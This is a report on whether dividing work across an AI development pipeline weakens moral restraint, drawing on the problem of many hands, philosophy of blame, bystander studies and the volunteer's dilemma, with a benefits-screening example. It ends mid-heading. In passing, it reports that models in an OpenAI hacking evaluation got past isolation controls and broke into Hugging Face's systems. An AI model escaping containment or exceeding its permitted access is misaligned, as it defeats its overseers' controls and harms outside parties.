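# Does spreading decisions across an AI development pipeline weaken moral restraint?

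## What is being asked, and how is the work on an AI system divided?

An AI system that harms someone is usually the work of many people. Some choose the data and train a model on it, others test the model, someone approves its release, and an office, a bank or a hospital uses it. With so many contributors, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the outcome, a difficulty that philosophers and lawyers call the problem of many hands. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) count AI as an especially severe case.

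That problem arises after a harm, when someone tries to assign responsibility for it. Before the harm, a person who does only part of a harmful thing may feel that it is not really their doing, and may go along with something they would have refused to do alone. If so, the ordinary way of building AI systems unintentionally weakens a safeguard, the conscience of the people who build them.

This report distinguishes felt responsibility, moral restraint and moral responsibility. Felt responsibility is how far a person regards an outcome as their own doing, which psychologists usually measure by asking for a rating. Moral restraint is refusing to take part in a harmful act, stopping it or reporting it, because it is wrong. Moral responsibility is whether the person deserves blame or praise for the outcome. A person can feel less responsible than they are, as when an engineer deserves a good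 deal of blame but feels nothing, or more responsible than they are, as when a junior tester feels dreadful about a failure that nobody could have foreseen.

Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, also distinguish moral responsibility from being a cause, from having duties that come with a role, and from being liable in law. They count an act as a cause if it was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. Nearly everyone who shaped an AI system passes that test, so passing it does little to establish blame. Accountability is a separate concept that means having to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and attach consequences. An organisation can create or abolish accountability by changing its rules.

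### Inside one company

An AI development pipeline is the sequence of work that takes a system from design to use. Designers build and train the system, evaluators test it and report what they find, and deployers release it or put it to use.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages for a model: research, when the company contains it in a sealed-off environment; internal deployment, when the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely; and external deployment, when the public gets access to it. Harm can occur before external deployment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an evaluation in which the company reduced models' safeguards to test their hacking ability. During the evaluation, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

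Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs the Claude models, divides the decision to go ahead among several people and groups. Subject experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. After deciding, they inform the board and a trust that appoints some of its members. The decision needs approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' systems pose much of the danger anyway.

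OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. These details may have changed since, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a revision was under way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also divides legal duties, making one corporate entity responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law and an Irish entity responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice.

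Some evaluators work for outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) whose staff examine models and safeguards on OpenAI's premises.

In both companies, the people who run the tests advise the executives, who make the decisions. An evaluator who thinks a model is unsafe can put that in writing and argue for it, and at Anthropic can also anonymously report a breach of the policy. Under these procedures, only executives can hold the model back, and they depend on evaluators for the reasons to do so.

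### Between companies

A different organisation often takes over once the base model exists. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that runs from the developer who trains the model, through one or more firms that adapt it for a particular purpose, to the organisation that uses it, and finally to a recipient, who bears the result and had no part in producing it.

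Sources use the word "deployer" differently. Reed and colleagues use it for the firm that adapts the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act reserves it for the organisation that uses the system, and OpenAI applies it to anyone who serves models or AI applications to end users. "Integrator" is a less ambiguous name for the firm in the middle, which does some designing and some deploying.

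Each party has its own decisions, its own knowledge and its own means of stopping things:

| Party | Decides | Knows | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Training data and goal, built-in safeguards, who gets access | The model's limits and known ways of failing, but little about its eventual uses | New releases; all use, if the model runs only on its own servers |
| Integrator | Which model to build on, what the product may do without approval | The product's purpose, but little about the inside of the model | Its own product |
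| Deploying organisation | Where to use the system, on whom, with what settings | Its own cases and what is at stake in them, but little about faults found earlier | Its own use |

The developer's knowledge does not reliably reach the user. Reed and colleagues give three reasons. Suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks come from interactions between several suppliers' components, so nobody can observe them until the system is running. Blame is hardest to assign in this last case, because every supplier may have done its own part competently.

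*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Breeze, a tool sold by the business software company HubSpot. Companies use Breeze to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human involvement. Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models, so an agent that alters a company's customer records is the joint product of OpenAI, HubSpot and the company itself. HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which its customers will run their agents, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. A human approves the agent's actions by default, but agents that start automatically when data change can work without approval.

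Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four autonomous agents, including Breeze, had none, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Companies disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. These counts rest on public information up to the end of 2025. Some companies may have controls and tests that they do not publish, but customers who rely on published material would not know about them.

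The full network is much larger than three parties. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds the firms that supply computing power and data, and intermediaries that fine-tune, monitor or deploy models for others. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, extracted business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations. They note that specialisation is efficient. This is enough to explain the division, even if nobody designed it to escape blame. One firm often fills several roles, as OpenAI does when it researches models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot.

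Many organisations work on AI systems, but their influence is unequal. In the same map, the best-connected tenth of companies accounted for about 80% of the ties between companies. The search began from 36 large model providers, which biases the result towards them. But Staufer and colleagues found the same concentration using a different method, with nearly all of their 30 agents running on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A designer's choices at one of those firms affect many products, while a deploying organisation's choices mostly affect its own cases.

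### An example: screening benefit claims

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to screen 100,000 claimants, 2% of whom are committing fraud. The model flags 80% of the fraudulent claimants and 3% of the honest ones. The agency suspends payment to everyone the model flags until a caseworker reviews their file.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
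| Honest | 2,940 | 95,060 | 98,000 |
| Total | 4,540 | 95,460 | 100,000 |

Of the 4,540 people who lose their payments, 2,940, or about 65%, have done nothing wrong. The model is right about 97% of honest claimants, but they outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so most of the people it flags are innocent. If it still caught the same 1,600 frauds, its error rate among honest claimants would have to fall from 3% to about 1.6% for the innocent to make up only half of those flagged.

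Three people produced this result. The designer chose the training goal, which shaped which mistakes the model learned to avoid. The evaluator measured the error. The deployer set the threshold, the score above which the model flags a claimant. A higher threshold would spare some honest people and let some fraud through. None of the three chose the 65%, which follows from the evaluator's two error figures and the fraud rate. The agency is responsible for knowing or estimating that rate. An evaluator who reports "3% error" is telling the truth, but the figure will reassure a deployer who never combines it with the fraud rate.

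Reed and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that accountability makes sense only where one party has both the knowledge and the ability to control. Here the evaluator has much of the knowledge and the deployer has the control. Philosophers disagree about whether any of the three is less to blame because the others took part.

### The claim in three links

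The suspicion that dividing the work weakens moral restraint, and that people suffer for it, is really a chain of claims:

1. Dividing the work lowers each person's felt responsibility.
2. Lower felt responsibility weakens moral restraint.
3. Weaker restraint produces more harm.

An experimenter can test whether dividing a decision changes how responsible people feel by having some people decide alone and others decide together, then comparing their ratings. Some researchers instead study the sense of agency, the experience of causing an action and its effects, which is narrower than feeling responsible for an outcome. The common phrase "diffusion of responsibility" covers both feeling less responsible and being less ready to act because others share the situation, but a study may show only one of these effects.

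The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement offers an explanation of why feeling responsible affects conduct. Self-condemnation restrains people, but they can switch it off, for example by shifting blame to a superior or sharing it among colleagues. Conscience is only one restraint, however. A deployer who feels a third responsible for the suspensions may still raise the threshold for fear of a lawsuit. The claimants are as well off as if conscience had prompted the change, but this is not moral restraint, and a study that measured only outcomes would not detect the difference.

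Whether one person's restraint reduces harm depends on what everyone else in the pipeline does. An evaluator's silence adds nothing to the harm if the deployer would have ignored a warning, and a designer's resignation prevents little if a replacement finishes the model. Restraint can also cause harm, as when someone blocks a system that makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers it would replace.

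Dividing the work can cause harm by leaving people without information they need, even if it does not weaken their sense of responsibility. A deployer who does not know that most of the flagged claimants are innocent has no reason to hold back, however responsible that deployer feels. Division can also do good, since an evaluator who did not build the model may catch what its designer missed or preferred not to see. A fair test of whether division weakens restraint therefore compares a divided decision with the same decision made by one person who has the same information.

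### Five things that division changes

Splitting up a decision changes several conditions, which can vary independently. The most obvious is the number of people who could act. In the benefits case, three people could act, whereas a single official might once have done everything.

A person is pivotal when their choice alone would change the outcome, given what the others do. This depends on more than the number of people involved. If a launch needs three signatures and all three people sign, each is pivotal, because any one of them could have stopped it. If it needs only a majority of the three and two are in favour, the third person's vote changes nothing. The same distinction applies to companies. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on several developers, and that if one paused while others continued, the world could end up less safe.

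Distance from the victim is a separate matter. The designer may know the claimants only as rows in a file, while the caseworker hears them on the telephone, and adding or removing colleagues changes neither. The presence of an authority is also separate. If the agency's director orders the launch, the evaluator who sends the test results along becomes an intermediary, someone who passes on an order or supplies a part but neither makes the decision nor carries out the final act. An order also gives everyone below the director someone to blame.

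The remaining condition is how much each person knows. In an AI pipeline, it may matter as much as the other four, and it calls for a different remedy. An evaluator who states the 65% plainly could change the deployer's mind even if no one's conscience was at fault.

An experimenter can change one of these conditions and hold the rest constant, but the AI engineers in interview studies face all of them at once. Company rules also seldom change just one. For example, Anthropic has committed to sharing its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. This informs more people, but it also gives each of them at least 199 others who might speak up instead. If knowledge strengthens restraint and the presence of others weakens it, the rule has opposing effects on restraint.

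## Does sharing a decision reduce anyone's actual responsibility?

Sharing a decision can reduce a person's moral responsibility, but only if it changes how much they contributed, what they knew, or what they could have done. Some philosophers dispute this view, which comes from a long effort to explain how organisations can do serious harm that nobody seems to be to blame for.

### The problem of many hands

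The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in an article about government, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Two common answers are to blame whoever is at the top and to blame the group as a whole. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility, and proposed judging officials one by one.

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds a person responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

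Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An oil executive who rewards drilling crews for speed is responsible when they skip a precaution, even without foreseeing which one, because any competent executive should know that hurried crews skip precautions. Thompson also holds that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options, and that they remain responsible for the one they chose.

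The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, and returned to it with Cooper, Laufer and other colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). She found the problem at four levels. Nobody in a software company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail as well as code. An example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* lists two software errors, a failed switch, and fewer safety features than on earlier machines, and notes that each contributor's small role made it easy to disown the outcome.

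Machine learning adds to the "many hands" behind a system, because developers build on trained models that are already the work of many people. It also lends plausibility to another of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability, the excuse that software always has bugs. A developer can present a 3% error rate as a fact of statistics, even though someone decided that 3% was acceptable. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing the resulting harms a technical challenge that people can meet.

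*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, uses a stronger definition. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book reserves the term "problem of many hands" for cases where it is reasonable to hold the group responsible but unreasonable to hold any individual in it responsible. Better records might show who was at fault for the Therac-25 accidents, but in a case that fits this definition, even perfect records would not identify a responsible individual.

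Dividing a decision can produce such a case by giving different people the knowledge and the control that blame requires. Suppose that the evaluator of the benefits model knows that most flagged claimants are innocent but cannot stop the launch. The deployer can stop it but has no way of knowing that they are innocent. The designer doesn't know how the agency will use the scores and has no say in it. Each of them has an excuse, even though together they had the knowledge and control needed to prevent the harm.

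### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

Indiana University's *Who Is Responsible* concludes that everyone who knowingly takes part in a group act is fully responsible for the outcome. It rejects the common assumption that an outcome carries a fixed quantity of responsibility, so that each person's share shrinks as more people join in. Its example is Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", in which a village of about 300 people stones one of its members to death. If the villagers split the blame equally, each would bear only 1/300 of it, and by the same reasoning a murderer with a million helpers would be almost innocent.

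The same arithmetic gives absurd results in the benefits case. Three people would each be responsible for 980 of the 2,940 innocent claimants who lose their payments. If the agency added a fourth signature to the approval form, each person's share would fall to 735, but the claimants would be just as badly off.

One person's blame for a shared decision doesn't reduce anyone else's, because there is no fixed total of blame to divide. The idea that it does may be appealing partly because compensation is a fixed sum, so one person's payment reduces what the others owe.

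A more careful version of the idea is that people who supply only part of a cause are less responsible for the result. Suppose two officials each issue an order that would have been enough to stop the payments. Neither can use the other's order as an excuse. Now suppose each order was only half of what was needed. Some philosophers hold that each official is then less responsible, and others deny it. But even if they are less responsible, the reason is the size of each official's own contribution, not the other's guilt, because the reduction would be the same if a computer fault had supplied the other half.

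### Parfit's rescue missions

In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) criticized the related habit of counting only one's own share of what a group achieves. In one example, a hundred people will die unless four rescuers work together, and nobody else can help. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. If the hundred lives are divided equally among the four, that rescuer's share for staying is only 25, so leaving looks better, even though the hundred would then die.

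The method can also err in the other direction. In a second example, a fifth person is ready to step in, and the rescuer could save ten people elsewhere. Dividing the hundred lives by four still credits the rescuer with 25 for staying, against ten for leaving. But if the rescuer leaves, the fifth person takes their place and all 110 people are saved.

In the benefits case, as in the first example, if the launch needs all three signatures, each person could have prevented all 2,940 wrongful suspensions by refusing to sign. Adding up the figures for all three people gives 8,820, three times the actual harm. The figures are consistent because each measures separately what one person could have prevented.

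The second example is less comfortable because it implies that a person whom others would replace may make no difference. Parfit responded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone harms nobody.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued for the same conclusion on different grounds. Kutz held that people who intentionally do their part in a joint project are accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference each of them makes. Kutz's best-known example is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which involved so many aircraft that one crew's absence would hardly have mattered, but each crew set out to help destroy the city.

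Kutz's account fits some parts of an AI development pipeline better than others. A designer hired to build a fraud detector for the agency joins its project. A volunteer who maintains a free software library the designer happens to use does not join it, and a company that sells access to a general-purpose model falls in between. Critics may object that the account makes a junior tester accountable for everything the agency does. Kutz can reply that the tester can be accountable for the whole outcome without being as blameworthy as the director who ordered it.

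### Blame and excuses in the benefits case

Small changes in the facts can turn any of the three from fully blameworthy to partly excused:

| | Fully blameworthy | Partly excused |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Knows the agency will suspend payments on a flag alone, and ignores false alarms in training | Warned against suspending payments before a human review, and did not expect the agency to ignore the warning |
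| Evaluator | Works out that 65% of flagged claimants are innocent and leaves it out of the report | Reports the 65% clearly, but has no power to stop the launch |
| Deployer | Reads the 65% and keeps the threshold low to meet a savings target | Receives only the "3% error" figure and does not ask what it means |

If all the facts in the middle column are true, each of the three contributed, knew enough and could have acted otherwise, so the involvement of the other two is no reason to judge any of them more gently.

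In the last column, the evaluator's excuse is good, though someone might ask whether the evaluator should have gone over the deployer's head. The deployer's excuse is weak because the agency could have done the sum itself.

An excuse can also depend on whether the duty was fair. Porter and colleagues say a duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. An evaluator who has two days to test the model and orders not to delay the launch has a duty that fails the last two conditions. The manager who set those terms is to blame for setting them, whether or not the evaluator is also to blame for keeping quiet.

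Thompson likewise looks for fault in the design of organisations, and suggests appointing named overseers to monitor and correct it. He also recommends describing outcomes precisely, because it may be hard to say who is responsible for "the benefits scandal" but easy to say who left the 65% out of the report. But Thompson admits that even after an investigator has assigned every error to someone, the harm can be out of all proportion to the errors.

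### "Someone else would have done it"

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a 1975 symposium with M. J. Scott-Taggart, Jonathan Glover distinguished two versions of the excuse that one's own part makes no difference. One is that the part is too small to matter. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit causes a fraction of the harm, even though no victim can detect that fraction.

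The other version of the argument is that someone else would have done the same thing. The bean example does not refute it, because if another bandit would have taken every bean the first one left, the first one's theft made nobody hungrier.

The case for this version is serious. If a refusal leaves the victims no better off and costs the refuser a job, it has no clear purpose and may even do harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered work on chemical and biological weapons and knows that a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job if he declines. A designer who stays on the benefits project to reduce its false alarms might reason the same way and might be right.

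Thompson replies that if the excuse that someone else would have done it works for one person, it works for everyone who could have taken that person's place. A group could then do something terrible on purpose without anybody being responsible. Someone could defend the excuse by accepting that result, since the potential replacements did nothing, but this would also make a hired killer innocent whenever the client could have hired another.

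Harry Frankfurt's 1969 argument also counts against the excuse that someone else would have done the work. Frankfurt imagined a man who does something for his own reasons, unaware that another person would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. The man could not have avoided the act, but he seems just as much to blame as he would if the other person had never existed, because that person played no part in his decision. The designer's potential replacement likewise plays no part in the harm.

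The factual premise is also often doubtful. Replacements may be slower, less skilled or unwilling, and a refusal may encourage others to refuse. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone else would build the same model and a 10% chance that a refusal would end the project. Refusing would then prevent an average of 294 wrongful suspensions.

The excuse therefore matters more for deciding what a person should do than for deciding who is to blame afterwards. It can justify staying in a bad project to make it less harmful, if the person really does so, but what the person does there is still their own act. Whether people behave worse when they believe their choice won't decide the outcome is a separate, experimental question.

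### Who could have prevented it?

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) define mathematically what it means to be able to prevent an outcome. They represent a decision as a tree in which people act in turn and can see all the earlier moves. A person is responsible for the outcome if, at some point on the path the group took, they had a strategy that would have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. A procedure allows diffusion of responsibility if it can lead to an outcome for which two or more people are responsible. Diffusion in this sense concerns people's power to prevent an outcome, not how they feel or behave.

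Their main example is American law-making. Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure.

Naumov and Tao prove that any procedure of this kind that never allows diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the decision unfolds, at some point one person alone can choose any of the possible outcomes. If only two people are involved, one of them must have that power from the start. So if a company's staff decide in turn, the company cannot give several people a real say and also ensure that only one of them is ever responsible.

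Suppose the designer, the evaluator and the deployer must approve the benefits model in that order, and any refusal stops it. If it launches, all three are responsible, because each could have refused. Now suppose the model would have done more good than harm, but the designer refuses. By this definition, nobody is responsible for the loss, because the designer could not have guaranteed a launch when the others might have refused, and the evaluator and the deployer never got to decide.

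In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) find the same pattern in the many American states where a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If the board refuses, neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed mercy alone. Requiring everyone's consent makes everyone responsible when an action goes ahead, but can leave nobody responsible when it is blocked.

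*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) gives the example of a dean who hands an unpopular decision to a committee of three, which decides by majority vote in a secret ballot. No member can guarantee the result, so no member is responsible. The dean, who could have decided alone, remains responsible whatever the committee chooses.

This definition is narrower than being pivotal. If the committee votes two to one, both members of the majority are pivotal, but neither could have guaranteed a different result beforehand. The definition also rests on the principle that Frankfurt attacked, that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. It gives the clemency board no responsibility for an execution that its members deliberately allowed, which is hard to accept as an account of blame. It is more useful for identifying who had the power to prevent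 what. Naumov and Tao recognise that this power is not enough when people lack information, so they also require people to know which choice would have prevented the outcome.

A group can also do what most of its members oppose. Suppose a panel of three will release a model only if it is accurate and its mistakes are reversible. One member believes both, another believes only that it is accurate, and the third believes only that its mistakes are reversible. If they vote on each question separately, both pass by two to one and the panel releases the model, although two members think it should not. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a group can be responsible for something even when none of its members is, which he calls the problem of "no hands". Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider such conclusions too hasty. In this example, at least, the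 two members who opposed release could see where the votes were leading and could have objected.

### Does AI add a new responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap of their own. The makers and operators of such a machine cannot fully predict or control what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them, and the machine itself cannot deserve blame.

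Others see the supposed responsibility gap as an old problem in a new setting. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that it always reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as agents. Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein (2025) say that large language models worsen the problem of many hands, and they look for responsibility in the interactions between organisations and individuals at several levels. In *Diffused responsibility*, a study of AI that advises doctors, Bleher and Braun (2022) argue that responsibility gaps arise when shared responsibility is managed poorly and are not inherent in the technology.

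Porter and colleagues take a middle position. They treat AI as a case of many hands, but point out that learning systems pursue goals without explicit instructions, which makes their behaviour harder to foresee. This difference matters because it weakens the knowledge condition for everyone. With older software, somebody could in principle have known what the program would do.

Still, people who release an unpredictable system usually know it is unpredictable, and they can be to blame for taking the risk. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI had chosen to lower the models' safeguards and decided how to isolate them. If a risk was reasonable and everyone took proper care, perhaps nobody is to blame for the result, but the same is true of a new drug with an unforeseeable side effect. The benefits model does not raise this problem, since its error rates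 were known before launch.

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that this debate focuses too much on assigning responsibility for past harms. Drawing on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young, Buddeberg argues that developers, users and citizens share a continuing duty to examine how AI is used, justify it to those affected and correct injustices. Young objected that people can deflect blame by pleading ignorance, hiding behind an employer or pointing to their own powerlessness, but none of these excuses removes a duty to improve things. However, a duty that everyone shares is easy to leave to others, so particular people need to be given specific tasks.

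### When feeling less responsible is a mistake

People are right to feel less responsible when they actually contributed less, knew less or had less control. The evaluator who reported the 65% figure and could not stop the launch is right to feel less responsible for the suspensions than the deployer who ignored that figure. But involving more people does not by itself justify feeling less responsible. If the evaluator could have stopped the launch alone, they would have no reason to feel less responsible just because two colleagues could have stopped it too.

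People sometimes cause their own loss of knowledge or control. A deployer who avoids reading the test results will feel less responsible for what they contain, but that feeling is unjustified. Similarly, a dean who passes a decision to a committee may feel relieved of responsibility for it but is still responsible.

When people in groups report feeling less responsible, psychologists need to check whether being in the group also changed what each person knew or could do. If each person had as much information and as much power to prevent the harm as they would have had alone, the lower ratings are probably an error. If the group outvoted some members, those members' lower ratings may be accurate. The wording of the question can also lower ratings. Asking three people to divide 100 points of responsibility among themselves forces their average down to about 33, even if all three believe they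 are fully to blame.

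## When several people could stop a harm, does each do less?

Each person usually does less when others could act too, although in some conditions the difference is small or disappears. A larger group also contains more people who might help, so the victim may not be worse off.

Most of the evidence comes from emergencies in which any one witness can get help, no matter how many others are present. A witness in a crowd resembles an evaluator who could stop a launch alone but has two colleagues who could do the same. People tend to help less when others are present, which psychologists call the bystander effect.

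### The seizure experiment

In 1964 an attacker stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York, and the *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched without calling the police. Later researchers questioned that account, but it led Darley and Latané, in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), to test whether the number of witnesses helped explain the reported inaction.

Each participant, a student at New York University, sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter had promised not to listen. All the other voices were recordings. In one, a student mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer and choke, begged for help and fell silent. The participant could get help by walking into the corridor, where an assistant was sitting.

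The main comparison involved 52 women, who differed in how many other people they believed were listening:

| Other bystanders | Participants | Reported before the victim's microphone went dead | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those who believed four others were listening did. The groups were small, but the differences were larger than chance would easily explain. Scores on tests of alienation, authoritarianism and similar traits did not predict who helped.

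Darley and Latané suggested three reasons for the result: responsibility for helping was spread over the group, blame for not helping was spread too, and a participant could suppose that somebody else had already gone for help. The last reason does not require a weaker conscience, since a person can care a great deal about the victim and still see no point in a second report. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the three.

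It also gives little direct evidence about felt responsibility. Darley and Latané wrote that the presence of others had reduced it, but they measured whether and how fast people reported. When they asked participants afterwards what had gone through their minds, the answers did not differ between the groups. Participants who had believed others were listening said this had not affected what they did. They were evidently wrong, so asking AI engineers whether their colleagues' presence affects them may not reveal much either.

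The people who failed to report were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these people were still undecided, caught between the fear of doing nothing and the fear of making fools of themselves. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) offer a rival explanation, in which other people's presence heightens a bystander's distress and some people, depending on their personality, reflexively freeze or avoid the situation. If so, the inaction does not come from a judgement about who is responsible. This explanation seems less relevant to an evaluator who has a week to write a report than to someone listening to a stranger choke.

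### When the effect shrinks

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from research conducted from the 1960s to 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. The reduction was smaller in dangerous situations and when the other bystanders could give physical support to someone who stepped in.

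In an earlier experiment led by Peter Fischer, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. According to the magazine The Psychologist, when the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, against 6% of those sitting with another person. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. The greater danger made lone participants slightly less likely to help, but it almost removed the effect of having someone else there.

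One likely reason is that obvious danger leaves little doubt that someone needs help. Another is that a companion is useful in a fight. Faults in AI systems more often resemble the mild case, since a figure like the benefits model's "3% error" does not sound like an emergency. An ally may still help an employee who objects to a launch, though the employee faces a manager's displeasure rather than physical harm.

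### The victim's chances

A victim needs only one person to act. If each of n bystanders helps with probability P, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. Darley and Latané gave this formula, and it changes the meaning of their results, because the fall in each person's readiness to help almost exactly cancelled the advantage of having more bystanders. A lone bystander had an 85% chance of reporting the seizure before it ended. With two bystanders, each had a 62% chance, which gives an 86% chance that at least one reported it. With five, each had a 31% chance, which gives 84%.

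The larger groups were slower to help, though. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had gone for help, but nobody who believed four others were listening had. Delay alone can injure someone who has stopped breathing.

Those groups of two and five were hypothetical, because each session had only one real participant. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied real groups, using surveillance footage of 219 public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. They counted anyone who tried to calm the conflict, for example by gesturing, blocking an aggressor or comforting a victim. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the incidents. The rate did not differ significantly between the three places, although people in central Cape Town feel much less safe.

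Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by about 1.1. At that rate, ten more bystanders would raise an 80% chance of help to about 91%.

This is compatible with the bystander effect, since fewer than four of the roughly 16 bystanders at an average incident intervened. Philpot and colleagues did not compare people in crowds with people alone, so they could not say whether each person would have been readier to act without the others. Their definition of a bystander also included any friends of the two people in conflict, who had more reason to step in than a stranger would. And people in a street can see whether anybody has intervened, whereas an employee usually can't see whether a colleague has already complained to the board.

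### The volunteer's dilemma

Economists and sociologists have a different explanation of the bystander effect, in which nobody's sense of responsibility changes. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, described a game in which everyone in a group benefits if one person volunteers, but each would prefer it to be somebody else.

Suppose n employees know about a fault in an AI system. If at least one of them reports it, every employee gains b, the value they place on averting the harm. Anyone who reports it loses c, in time, trouble or damage to a career, and c is less than b. Let q be the probability that a given employee stays silent.

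An employee who reports the fault gets b − c for certain. An employee who stays silent gets b unless all n − 1 colleagues are silent too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). Silence is therefore worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average.

If everyone were sure to report, any one of them could save the cost by keeping quiet. If everyone were sure to keep quiet, any one of them would do better to report. So if they all behave alike, they must settle at the point where the two choices are worth the same:

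b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

This gives q^(n−1) = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that nobody reports is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the cost of reporting is a quarter of the benefit, the results are:

| People who know | Chance that a given person stays silent | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 82% | 20.5% |
| 200 | 99.3% | 24.8% |

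The chance that everyone stays silent rises from about 6% with two people to about 21% with eight. It rises slowly as the group grows further and never reaches 25%. The last row uses the minimum number of employees with whom Anthropic has promised to share its unredacted risk reports.

The chance that all of an employee's colleagues stay silent is 25%, however many colleagues there are, because that is the level at which reporting is just worth the trouble. The group fails only if the employee stays silent too, and that becomes more likely as the group grows. Employees gain nothing from being able to leave the job to someone else, because each ends up with b − c on average, the same as if they had reported for certain.

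In a group of 200, each person cares as much about the harm as they would alone, because b does not change with group size. They stay silent because they expect someone else to speak. Dividing work could therefore make people less likely to stop a harm without making them feel less responsible for preventing it.

The game rests on strong assumptions. Everyone faces the same burden for acting and gets the same benefit if someone acts, and everyone knows this. They decide at the same moment, without talking to each other. One report is always enough, whereas a real manager may ignore the first complaint and listen to the third. The game also assumes that everyone who volunteers bears the burden, but *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) showed that the chance of nobody acting still rises with the size of the group when only one of the volunteers bears it.

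The calculation also assumes that everyone follows the same strategy. The game has other stable outcomes in which one person always reports and the rest rely on them, so the fault never goes unreported. People who cannot talk to each other have no way to choose that person, which is one argument for naming someone in advance.

### How people play it

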